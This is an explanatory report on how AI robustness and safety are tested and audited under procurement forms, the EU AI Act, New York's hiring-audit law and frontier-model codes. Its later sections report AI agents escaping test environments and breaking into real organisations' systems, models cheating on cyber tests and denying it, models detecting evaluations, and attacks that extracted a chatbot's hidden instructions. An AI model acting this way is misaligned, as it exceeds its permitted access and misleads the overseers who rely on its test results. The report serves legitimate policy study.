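| MEASURE 2.5: document limits on generalising beyond development conditions | "What conditions does the model perform poorly under?" | The comparison with development conditions |
| MEASURE 2.3: demonstrate performance in conditions similar to deployment | "Under what conditions has the system been tested?" | Similarity to the buyer's setting |
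| MEASURE 2.6: show that the system can fail safely beyond its knowledge limits | "How does the AI system handle outliers?" | Safe failure and the risk tolerance |
| MEASURE 1.1: document risks that the organisation cannot or will not measure | None | The whole item |

The change in the first row matters most for distribution shift. To satisfy MEASURE 2.5, the triage company has to describe the limits of its experience, and anything beyond them counts as a limitation even if nobody has seen the model fail there. The form instead asks where the model performs poorly, so a company that has never tested its model at a fourth hospital knows of no poor performance there and can honestly leave it out. The form also asks about the system's limitations in general, but a supplier can answer that question without mentioning untested conditions.

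"Outliers" is also a poor substitute for robustness. An outlier is a single record far from the rest, such as a pulse of 900. The fourth hospital's 85-year-olds are ordinary patients there, and a note containing "CP" looks normal everywhere.

### The triage company fills in the form

Suppose the company answers truthfully but volunteers nothing, and reports its clean test on 3,000 urgent cases.

| Prompt | Company's answer | What the fourth hospital learns |
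|---|---|---|
| Intended Domain | Emergency departments | The company considers the model suitable for this hospital |
| Test Data | 3,000 urgent cases from three hospitals | This hospital was not among the test sites |
| Performance Metrics | No dangerous misses; users can compare rankings with final diagnoses | The miss rate is probably below 0.1% at the three test hospitals, and there is a way to check it here |
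| Robustness | The software rejects impossible values | Nothing about valid records that mean something different here |
| Poor Conditions | Very short or missing notes | One known weakness, and nothing about untested conditions |
| Data Protection | NIST AI RMF | Nothing about how the model performs |

The answer on test data is the most useful. A doctor who reads it can ask which record system those hospitals use, how old their patients are and what their nurses mean by "CP". The monitoring question also helps, since the hospital could compare the rankings with final diagnoses each month and notice a problem once the model is in use. But the purchasing officer sees a complete form with an impressive result and no serious weakness, and may have no reason to call the doctor.

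A more candid company could write under "Poor Conditions" that it had not tested the model with other record systems, other shorthand or a much older population. Kuehnert and colleagues report that the coalition's reviewers mainly check that suppliers have answered every question, so the coalition wouldn't necessarily treat this form as better than the first. The candid company also looks riskier than a competitor that knows just as little about its model but doesn't say so.

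Virginia's form leaves less room for vague prose but reduces the evidence further, to yes-or-no answers. In the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan*, an official marks whether the supplier provided its validation method and then whether it is adequate for the state's use. The official does the same for performance results. The second answer is valuable because it requires someone on the buyer's side to judge the evidence. But with no set threshold for adequacy, the official must decide what is enough, and may know less about that than the supplier.

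### What a buyer can enforce

Buyers have good reasons to use such forms anyway. A small city can send one at almost no cost, and it learns something important if a supplier can't name its test data. The form also puts the supplier's claims in writing, and if the contract incorporates them, a false answer may be a breach that entitles the buyer to a remedy. The two parties can agree on a threshold themselves, without waiting for a regulator to solve the research problem.

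The value of a promise about a model's performance depends on what it specifies. A promise of "high accuracy" means almost nothing, because nobody can establish what would break it. "No dangerous misses in 3,000 cases from three hospitals" is precise and may be true, but the model could still fail at a fourth hospital. A useful promise would cover that hospital's own patients.

Public buyers can add such a promise to the EU's voluntary model contract clauses for AI. A Commission-supported expert group updated the clauses in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The full version repeats the AI Act's requirement for an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and leaves the details to annexes that the buyer and supplier complete. A hospital gains little over the Act if it accepts the supplier's standard text in the annexes, but it can negotiate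 a maximum miss rate for its own patients, which is an outcome requirement that Article 15 doesn't contain.

Even a clear limit can be hard to enforce. Suppose the contract allows the model to miss at most 2% of urgent patients at the fourth hospital, and doctors review a random sample of 150 urgent cases. A model that misses exactly 2% of urgent patients will miss three in the sample on average, but sometimes more by chance. If the hospital claims a breach only when it finds seven or more misses, it will wrongly accuse that model's supplier about 3% of the time. But a model that misses 5% of urgent patients will still pass about 37% of the time.

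With 1,000 urgent cases and a limit of 28 misses, the risk of a wrongful accusation stays about the same, and the model that misses 5% of urgent cases will almost never pass. If one patient in five is urgent, the hospital needs about 5,000 arrivals to collect 1,000 urgent cases, and its doctors and the supplier have to agree on which patients were urgent. A large hospital could do this within months. A small one might need much longer, and would be using the model to rank its queue in the meantime, unless it can run the test on past records before it signs the contract.

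Suppliers may also refuse the promise or charge for it, since they would be insuring the hospital against a shift they can't predict. The hospital could at least use the price as a rough sign of the supplier's confidence.

### How buyers use the answers

The best evidence on vendor forms comes from a recent, fairly small study by Kuehnert and colleagues, who analysed 39 completed GovAI forms and interviewed 19 people, nine from suppliers and ten from public bodies. Two researchers scored the forms on a three-point transparency scale designed by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group.

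Suppliers did best at explaining what their systems were for, and 16 of the 39 forms received the top score for this. Twenty-two forms received the lowest score on training data. Twenty-one reported no performance results, and 18 of those named a metric without giving a number. One supplier claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so buyers couldn't easily compare products. Some suppliers answered the question about performance by reporting how much staff time their product saved.

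The interviews suggest why. Suppliers saw the form partly as advertising, because the coalition publishes many completed forms in a searchable registry. They also feared that competitors would obtain their answers through public records requests. Some had built their products on another company's model and didn't know how that company had trained it. A mandatory form wouldn't give them that information, and might only produce more careful evasions.

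Buyers wanted different things from the answers. Some looked for evidence on training data and bias, while one finance specialist didn't care how a system worked and asked only "how does it solve the problem?" Buyers and suppliers both acknowledged that public bodies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed technical answers. A better question about distribution shift would therefore help only if someone at the fourth hospital could recognise a bad answer.

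The form worked better as the start of a conversation. One privacy specialist described a supplier that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the agency not to use the answer against it, and the two then worked on the system together. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the form this way and adding audits, pilot projects or direct tests. For the triage model, the vague answer under "Poor Conditions" would be a reason to call the company and ask for a trial on the hospital's past records.

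Kuehnert and colleagues volunteered with the coalition and recruited many of their interviewees through it, so they may have heard from unusually engaged buyers. The forms mostly described products for local government, such as chatbots and tools for reviewing permits, and a hospital might press its suppliers harder. The researchers also didn't follow individual purchases, so it is unknown how often an answer changes a buyer's decision or whether any government has enforced an answer through a contract.

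When a supplier's answers are too vague to judge, the agencies in the study often look for a certificate instead, such as SOC 2 or one based on an ISO standard. They treat it as a sign that the supplier is well run, since no comparable certificate covers how the model behaves in their setting.

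## What audits and certificates can establish

An auditor compares evidence with a criterion, which can require a document or a result. Suppose a company reports that its triage model missed 18% of urgent patients at a hospital whose records it had kept out of training. The company passes if the criterion requires only a robustness test report, but fails if it requires a miss rate of at most 2% at such a hospital.

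If an audit requires only a test report, two auditors will almost always agree on whether one exists, they can check in minutes, and a company that never tested its model will fail. A miss rate is harder to audit because auditors need labelled patient cases and a defensible threshold. As a middle option, an auditor could require that the test use patients from a hospital that supplied no training data and that outside doctors label the cases. This would exclude the weakest reports without setting a maximum miss rate.

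### Yes/no versions of Article 15

On its AI Act page about Article 15, the German research organisation Fraunhofer lists four criteria that a checker can answer with yes or no and, separately, six that "require a contextual assessment". The page doesn't pair the two lists, but each yes/no criterion is closely related to one that is harder to check.

| Yes/no item | What the triage company could show | Related item that needs judgement |
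|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, error rates and limits are on record | No dangerous misses in 3,000 cases from three hospitals | Accuracy thresholds suit the intended use |
| Robustness test reports exist | A report on noisy records from the same hospitals | Testing covers all relevant scenarios |
| Cybersecurity test evidence exists | A report by hired hackers | Protections are strong and appropriate |
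| An alert system is in place | An alarm for sudden changes in the rankings | The system performs reliably in real-world conditions |

The company can answer yes four times without having seen a single record from the fourth hospital. The alert system is useful and goes beyond what Article 15 expressly requires. But without labels, it can detect only visible changes, such as older patients, and would not be triggered in the "CP" example.

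The right-hand column contains most of what the hospital's doctors want to know, but Fraunhofer gives no method or threshold for deciding those items. A company that turns the page into software will find the yes/no items much easier to program and could then drop the others from its checks.

### Automating the harder checks

*Governance-as-Code* tries to automate some of the judgements too. It concerns generative systems, such as chatbots, and identifies seven gaps between them and the AI Act's requirements:

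- The same question can produce different answers.
- A company that builds on another firm's model may not know what data went into it.
- A system's behaviour can change without a formal modification.
- Automated agents can act faster than a person can review them.
- Open-ended text has no single accuracy figure.
- A model may develop abilities that nobody foresaw.
- Bias can lie in the tone or emphasis of an answer, with no decision to compare.

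The framework covers these gaps with 43 automated checks, nine of them for Article 15. For robustness, the provider sets a minimum pass rate with the formula

threshold = max(floor, baseline − δ)

The baseline is the level the provider claimed in its technical documentation, δ is the largest drop the provider will tolerate, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. With a baseline of 96%, a δ of 3 points and a floor of 90%, the system must pass 93% of the tests. The software stores these numbers with their sources, so an assessor can see how the provider reached 93% and dispute it. This is better than hiding a constant in a program or relying on an auditor's private judgement.

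Under the formula, a provider can also lower the threshold by claiming less. If the provider had claimed only 92%, the threshold would have dropped to 90%. The floor limits how far the threshold can drop, but someone has to set that floor, and emergency triage has no accepted figure. Similarly, the framework replaces bias in wording with eight measurable proxies, such as how cautious or directive the advice is, and checks whether they change when only the user's apparent age, income, region or gender changes. *Governance-as-Code* acknowledges that this will miss any bias the proxies don't capture.

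Its robustness tests consist of attacks, such as hidden instructions and prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. It handles accidental change separately, under Article 9 on risk management, by watching for shifts in a system's output and changes to the documents the system draws on. One of its two trial systems, a high-risk advice chatbot, shows why repeated checks help. The company rebuilt the chatbot's document collection every week, and over six weeks, three rebuilds raised the rate of invented answers on a fixed set of 500 questions from 3.2% to 7.1%. The company's factsheet stayed the same. Article 43 of the Act requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", and the model itself had not changed. The automated check flagged the first rebuild because the collection no longer matched the version the company had assessed.

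The checks found all eight problems that lawyers and engineers had confirmed by hand, and took 18 hours of work instead of 72. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures. This gives good reason to think that software can take over much of the evidence collection, but less reason to think that the chatbot had only eight serious problems, because the checks were compared with a single manual audit based on one reading of the Act.

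### Who checks whom

Under Article 43, most providers of high-risk systems assess their own systems. For every category in Annex III except biometrics, the provider follows a procedure called internal control. It checks its quality management system, for which it can follow EN 18286, and examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules. An authority can ask for the documentation later, but no outsider has to read it before the system is sold. If the triage model falls under Annex III alone, the company decides whether the model's robustness is "appropriate".

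Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must do the assessment. If there is no robustness standard, a face recognition system therefore needs an outside check, but an emergency triage system does not.

If the triage model counts as a medical device of Class IIa or above, a notified body reviews it, and Article 43 makes the AI Act's requirements part of that review. Under Annex VII, a notified body that is not satisfied with the company's tests must carry out adequate tests itself, but it has no more data from the fourth hospital than the company does. EN 18285, the European standard meant to provide a framework for these assessments, was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité.

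Certification of management systems is separate and mostly voluntary. ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone. A certification body audits the company, and a national accreditation body may check the certification body. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems.

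An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate states that an auditor found the company's AI management system to meet the standard within a given scope, such as "design and support of emergency triage software". It does not cover how well the software performs, even if the scope names the product. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars companies from putting the certification mark on a product or using it in any way that suggests the product conforms. This rule is meant to prevent buyers from taking the certificate as evidence that the triage model works.

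### New York's impact ratio

The AI Act's high-risk assessments don't become mandatory until December 2027, so the best evidence on compulsory AI audits comes from New York City. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". It applies to automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. The detailed rule, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws, requires an audit every year and gives this formula:

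impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. American agencies use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 or even 0.2 has complied, although it may still face a claim under other discrimination laws.

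For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer may use the scores very differently. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is then 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 18 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.11.

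### A choice between fairness measures

The city required impact ratios, choosing one fairness measure over others that can conflict with it. For example, a tool might screen two groups of 100 applicants, with 50 qualified people in the first and 20 in the second. It selects 50 people from the first group, 40 of them qualified, and 20 from the second, 16 of them qualified. In both groups it selects 80% of the qualified applicants, and 80% of those it selects are qualified, so it treats the groups equally by these two measures. But it also selects 20% of the unqualified applicants in the first group and only 5% in the second, and its impact ratio is 0.4.

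No adjustment can make all these measures equal. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, t the share of qualified people the tool selects, and v the share of its selections who are qualified. The tool selects a fraction pt/v of the whole group, and a fraction pt(1 − v)/v of the group is both selected and unqualified. Dividing by the unqualified share, 1 − p, gives

share of unqualified people selected = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

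If two groups have the same t and v but different p, the left-hand side must differ unless the tool selects no unqualified people. Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity, which is closely related to the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues, in 2017. The selection rate pt/v also differs, even for a tool that makes no mistakes. To raise the impact ratio to 0.8 while still selecting 50 people from the first group, the tool would have to select 40 from the second. Only 20 people in the second group are qualified, so at least half of the selections from it would be wrong.

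The city's choice is easier to audit, because an auditor can count who was selected, whereas nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. But the impact ratio ignores qualifications, so an auditor can't use it to tell a good tool from a useless one. A tool that selected people at random would have a ratio close to 1 in a large sample.

### Other employers' data

The rule on data allows distribution shift in these audits. An employer that has never used the tool, or that has contributed records of its own, may rely on an audit that uses other employers' records. The rule sets no minimum for that contribution.

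Suppose other employers supply records of 4,950 men and 4,950 women, and the tool selected 40% of each. One employer adds records of 50 men and 50 women, from which the tool selected 20 men and 10 women. Its own impact ratio is 0.5. In the combined data, the tool selected 2,000 of 5,000 men and 1,990 of 5,000 women, so the published ratio is 0.995. The calculation is correct, but it mostly describes applicants to other companies. The fourth hospital has the same problem with the triage company's test results.

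In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit had used. Three quarters of the audit reports used records of real applicants and 16% used test data, which the rule permits when there are too few real records. Some auditors had generated the test scores with a random number function, so their audits could supply the required document without providing any information about the tool.

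Missing answers are a more common weakness. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues estimated the possible effect by assigning all the unknown applicants to one group at a time. If a tool selects 40 of 100 women and 45% of men, the ratio for women is 0.89. If another 50 women apply without giving their sex, the tool selects between 40 and 90 of 150 women, and the ratio is between 0.59 and 1.33. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants resemble the known ones, the figure falls to 28%.

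Auditors could also misapply the formula. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which can't happen if the auditor divides by the rate of the most-selected group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, in some cases without demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor recorded a failure.

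The rule requires auditors to be independent but doesn't require them to have any qualifications. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rule also leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, has an official page for the rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), where one public comment argued that the city should regulate the auditors too.

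### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster et al., 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers in the autumn of 2023 and searched the websites of 391 employers for audits, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the students' finds and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the use of a tool. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the sample came from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not hold for other kinds of work.

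These figures don't show that the other 373 employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

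An employer may also have reason to keep an audit private, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help the plaintiff in a discrimination case. Such a case could cost far more than the fines, which are at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year for a single violation. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

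The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the right agency. DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

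DCWP's carelessness is a more likely cause of this gap than a vague criterion. The Comptroller found that DCWP had neither used its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. Both reviews checked compliance with the law's formalities, so neither the one problem nor the 17 is a count of biased tools. DCWP has since accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it has a new commissioner, more staff and a research division. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects DCWP to scrutinise algorithmic decisions more aggressively.

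### What audits expose and deter

Defenders of audits can reply that even a crude check finds serious failures and gives companies a reason to avoid them. Evidence from New York gives some support to the first claim. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8, and most of those figures would probably have stayed private without the law. Wright and colleagues had earlier found only nine such ratios among 386. Their share is lower partly because they counted individual ratios, while an audit containing many ratios needs only one below 0.8 to count towards the 53%.

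The advice chatbot in *Governance-as-Code* is another example. Its owner had not tested it against attacks. When someone later tried 200 attacks, 23% made the chatbot reveal its hidden instructions and 8% drew out advice it was supposed to withhold. An auditor who asked only whether a test report existed would have found that the owner had not done the tests, but not how often attacks succeeded.

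There is less evidence of deterrence in New York. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York jobs because of the law. Whether this reduced discrimination depends on how its human recruiters choose candidates.

Stronger evidence comes from audits that measured results and named the companies. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three companies' software for classifying faces by gender. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a 2019 paper and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points at all three. Two companies that the first audit had not covered had error rates of 31% and 22.5% for the same group. The comparison suggests that publicity contributed to the improvement, although the three companies knew the test and could have tuned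 their software to it.

It also matters who chooses the auditor. Under Local Law 144, the employer does. Factories in Gujarat, India, also chose their own pollution auditors before an experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues, published in 2013. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

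A similar audit of the triage model would use an assessor the company didn't choose and records from hospitals the company had never seen. Its chance of finding a failure depends on how common failures are. If the model fails at half of all hospitals, a random sample of five has a 97% chance of including at least one where it fails. If it fails at one hospital in ten, the chance is only 41%, and the fourth hospital could still be untested.

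## Frontier-model safety tests as legal duties

The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and are built into other companies' products. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which stems from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the EU market. The Act presumes this risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*).

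The same article requires adequate cybersecurity, but Nolte and colleagues found no equivalent there of Article 15's robustness duty. If the triage company built its next version on a general-purpose language model, that model's developer would have no explicit duty to make sure it could handle older patients or unfamiliar shorthand. The triage company alone would bear the robustness duty, for a model it had not trained. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from the political negotiations, because the first draft of the Act did not cover general-purpose models.

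### Which protocols exist

No harmonised standard covers Article 55. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, all of which concern high-risk systems. Developers, government institutes and non-profit evaluators have built their own test methods and share some of them. These methods include sets of questions on dangerous subjects, simulated computer networks for a model to attack, and trials in which novices attempt a task with and without a model's help.

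These methods are still changing. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models before their release, reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that it then tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests, before resuming most of them around 1 October. A law requiring the institute's earlier protocol would have made an unsafe test compulsory.

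### The EU's code of practice

Until a harmonised standard exists, Article 55 lets developers rely on a code of practice. Independent experts drafted one, and the Commission published it in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code as voluntary but adequate for demonstrating compliance. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code does not create a presumption of conformity. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not a signatory, so it has to show compliance by other means.

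Under that chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer writes a risk-management framework, applies it to each model before release and sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. METR (2025), a non-profit evaluator, published a template framework whose headings follow the same steps.

Developers must assess every model for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other risks. For each risk, they describe scenarios, evaluate the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate".

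The code requires evaluations to have external validity, which means that their results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. It allows a developer to show this by documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real world. A developer could do this conscientiously and still not know whether the differences matter.

In the code, "state of the art" means the forefront of research, beyond best practice, whereas in the Commission's request for standards it meant accepted good practice. Developers who sign the code therefore commit to some methods that may be too new for anyone to have validated.

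After the analysis, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. It defines "tiers", which are levels of capability such as the ability to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack without help. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above what the model has reached. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must not proceed until it has reduced the risk. This rule is close to an outcome requirement and could stop a release, but the developer defines the tiers, decides what is acceptable and judges whether its own model meets that standard.

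The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares companies' frameworks with the code, says this step requires "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". That is stricter than the code itself, which requires measurable capability levels and an explanation of how the developer judges risk from them.

The developer must add a safety margin that allows for weak tests, later improvements and safeguards that people may get around, but the code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. Suppose a developer sets a tier at 50% success on a cyber test and treats any score above 40% as reaching it. A new model scores 35% and goes on sale. Three months later, users give it better tools and it scores 52%. The ten-point margin was too small, though the developer may have had no way of knowing that. The code requires the margin to take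 account of how accurate similar assessments were in the past, so a developer that recorded how far its earlier scores rose after release could base the margin on those records.

Independent external evaluators must also assess the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model no riskier than an earlier one that already met the code's conditions. The second is for a developer that has searched for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. The developer can then proceed without them, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty.

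The report to the AI Office must justify the decision to release the model and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official who reads these samples may notice that a model failed because of a broken tool or a refusal, which a score alone would not show.

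### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment, but the law doesn't require any particular test or any outside assessor. A developer would comply if it made modest promises and kept them. Because breaking a promise could bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, lawyers have a reason to prefer modest promises to ambitious ones.

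SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It sets no numerical threshold for the probability of such an event, so the developer still decides how high a probability to accept.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended version, which is largely modeled on California's law, replaces the prohibition, for which there was no agreed test, with a duty to publish a framework and keep to it. The Act is due to apply from 1 January 2027.

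| | EU Act and code | California | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Evaluate with state-of-the-art methods | Describe and follow own approach | Describe and follow own approach |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | Disclose their role | Disclose their role |
| Who sets the threshold | The developer, which must justify it to the AI Office | The developer | The developer |
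| Reporting a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Generally within 72 hours |
| Highest fine | Generally 3% of yearly turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The American laws require less than the EU code, but they make more of the required material public. Under the EU code, the AI Office receives the full framework and model report, while the public gets only summaries, and only where publishing them is necessary to deal with the risk.

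### Whether a test brings out everything a model can do

If a model completes a dangerous task in a test, the testers know it can, but they learn much less if it fails, because they may have used poor instructions, weak tools or too few attempts. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's abilities.

Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts. Testers who allow it one attempt will record a 2% success rate. Someone who can make 100 independent attempts and recognise a success has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, of getting at least one. The testers' figure is correct for a single attempt, but it understates the risk from a patient attacker.

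The code requires testers to match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model, and the tools that ordinary users are likely to connect to it. Testers can match only attackers and tools that already exist, and people will invent new techniques after the release, so no score guarantees an upper limit on what a model can do. The code therefore requires an updated report when new tools or more computing power materially change a model's abilities.

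Test scores can also be too high because models cheat. The AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A model that finds a way around a task gets credit for a skill it may not have, although skill at finding workarounds can itself be dangerous. Most of the models did not admit to cheating when asked, so testers have to read the records of what a model did, which takes far longer than reading a score.

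### Models that suspect a test

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves roughly the same way during the test as in everyday use. A model that can tell when it is being tested may do well in the test and badly in everyday use.

In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in 96% of cases considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developer intends. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic said that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

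OpenAI has given a similar account, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the research report behind the institute's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

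To interpret the 96% figure, a regulator would need to know whether the suspicion changes what the model does and how often it occurs in ordinary use. The model might have done the same thing without the suspicion, so the figure doesn't show how often its behavior changed. The model might also have the same suspicion while working for real customers, in which case the tests would resemble real use.

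Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no bad behaviour. If the tests represent real use, the developer can state with 95% confidence that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of such cases. Now suppose that in 960 of the tests the model considered that it might be in an evaluation and, in the worst case, that this thought alone was enough to make it behave. Those 960 tests then provide no evidence about how the model acts when it believes its actions are real. With only the other 40 tests to rely on, the upper limit rises to about 7%. That figure may still be too low, because tests that don't arouse suspicion may be unusually simple.

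The code lists a model's ability to detect whether it is being evaluated as a source of risk, and its definition of deception covers a model that detects a test and deliberately underperforms. But it only requires developers to use state-of-the-art techniques to "minimise" the risk of deception during tests. If the best available techniques don't work well, a developer can apply all of them, comply fully and still get test results that don't predict how the model behaves in use.

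Another part of the code may have more effect. Developers must update their report when developments "materially undermine the external validity" of their evaluations. A finding like the institute's could well qualify, at least for evaluations of a model's behavior rather than its capabilities. The developer would then have to explain to the AI Office why it still considers the risk acceptable.

### Where a threshold should lie

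Even with better tests, someone would still have to decide how much risk is too much. For example, one risk listed in the code is that a model might significantly lower the barriers to obtaining dangerous weapons, and testing wouldn't settle what "significantly" means.

Suppose 5 out of 100 novices complete a hazardous laboratory task without a model, and 10 out of another 100 complete it with one. The difference is five percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 12 points, so the result is consistent both with the model giving no help and with it raising the success rate from 5% to 17%. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to about 3 to 7 points, and the developer could be confident that the model helps.

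The developer still couldn't tell from the trial whether to release the model. The expected harm also depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how many would get past the other obstacles, and how much damage a successful attack would do. No test of the model measures any of these. The code requires developers to gather such information from other sources, such as expert interviews and past incidents, but little of it exists for attacks that have rarely or never happened. Two careful developers could run the same trial, make different assumptions about the number of attackers, and reach opposite decisions, as two companies could when they applied the draft ISO/IEC robustness standard to the same model.

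The threshold that decides which models the law covers is much easier to apply, because a developer can count training operations. But it may stop singling out the most dangerous models. The chairs who led the chapter's drafting assumed the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies, and warned of estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years.

### Enforcement since August 2026

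The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, just after two serious incidents. OpenAI had disclosed that its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models got into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Foo (2026) reported for Reuters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public.

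The Commission began by sending information requests in late August to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

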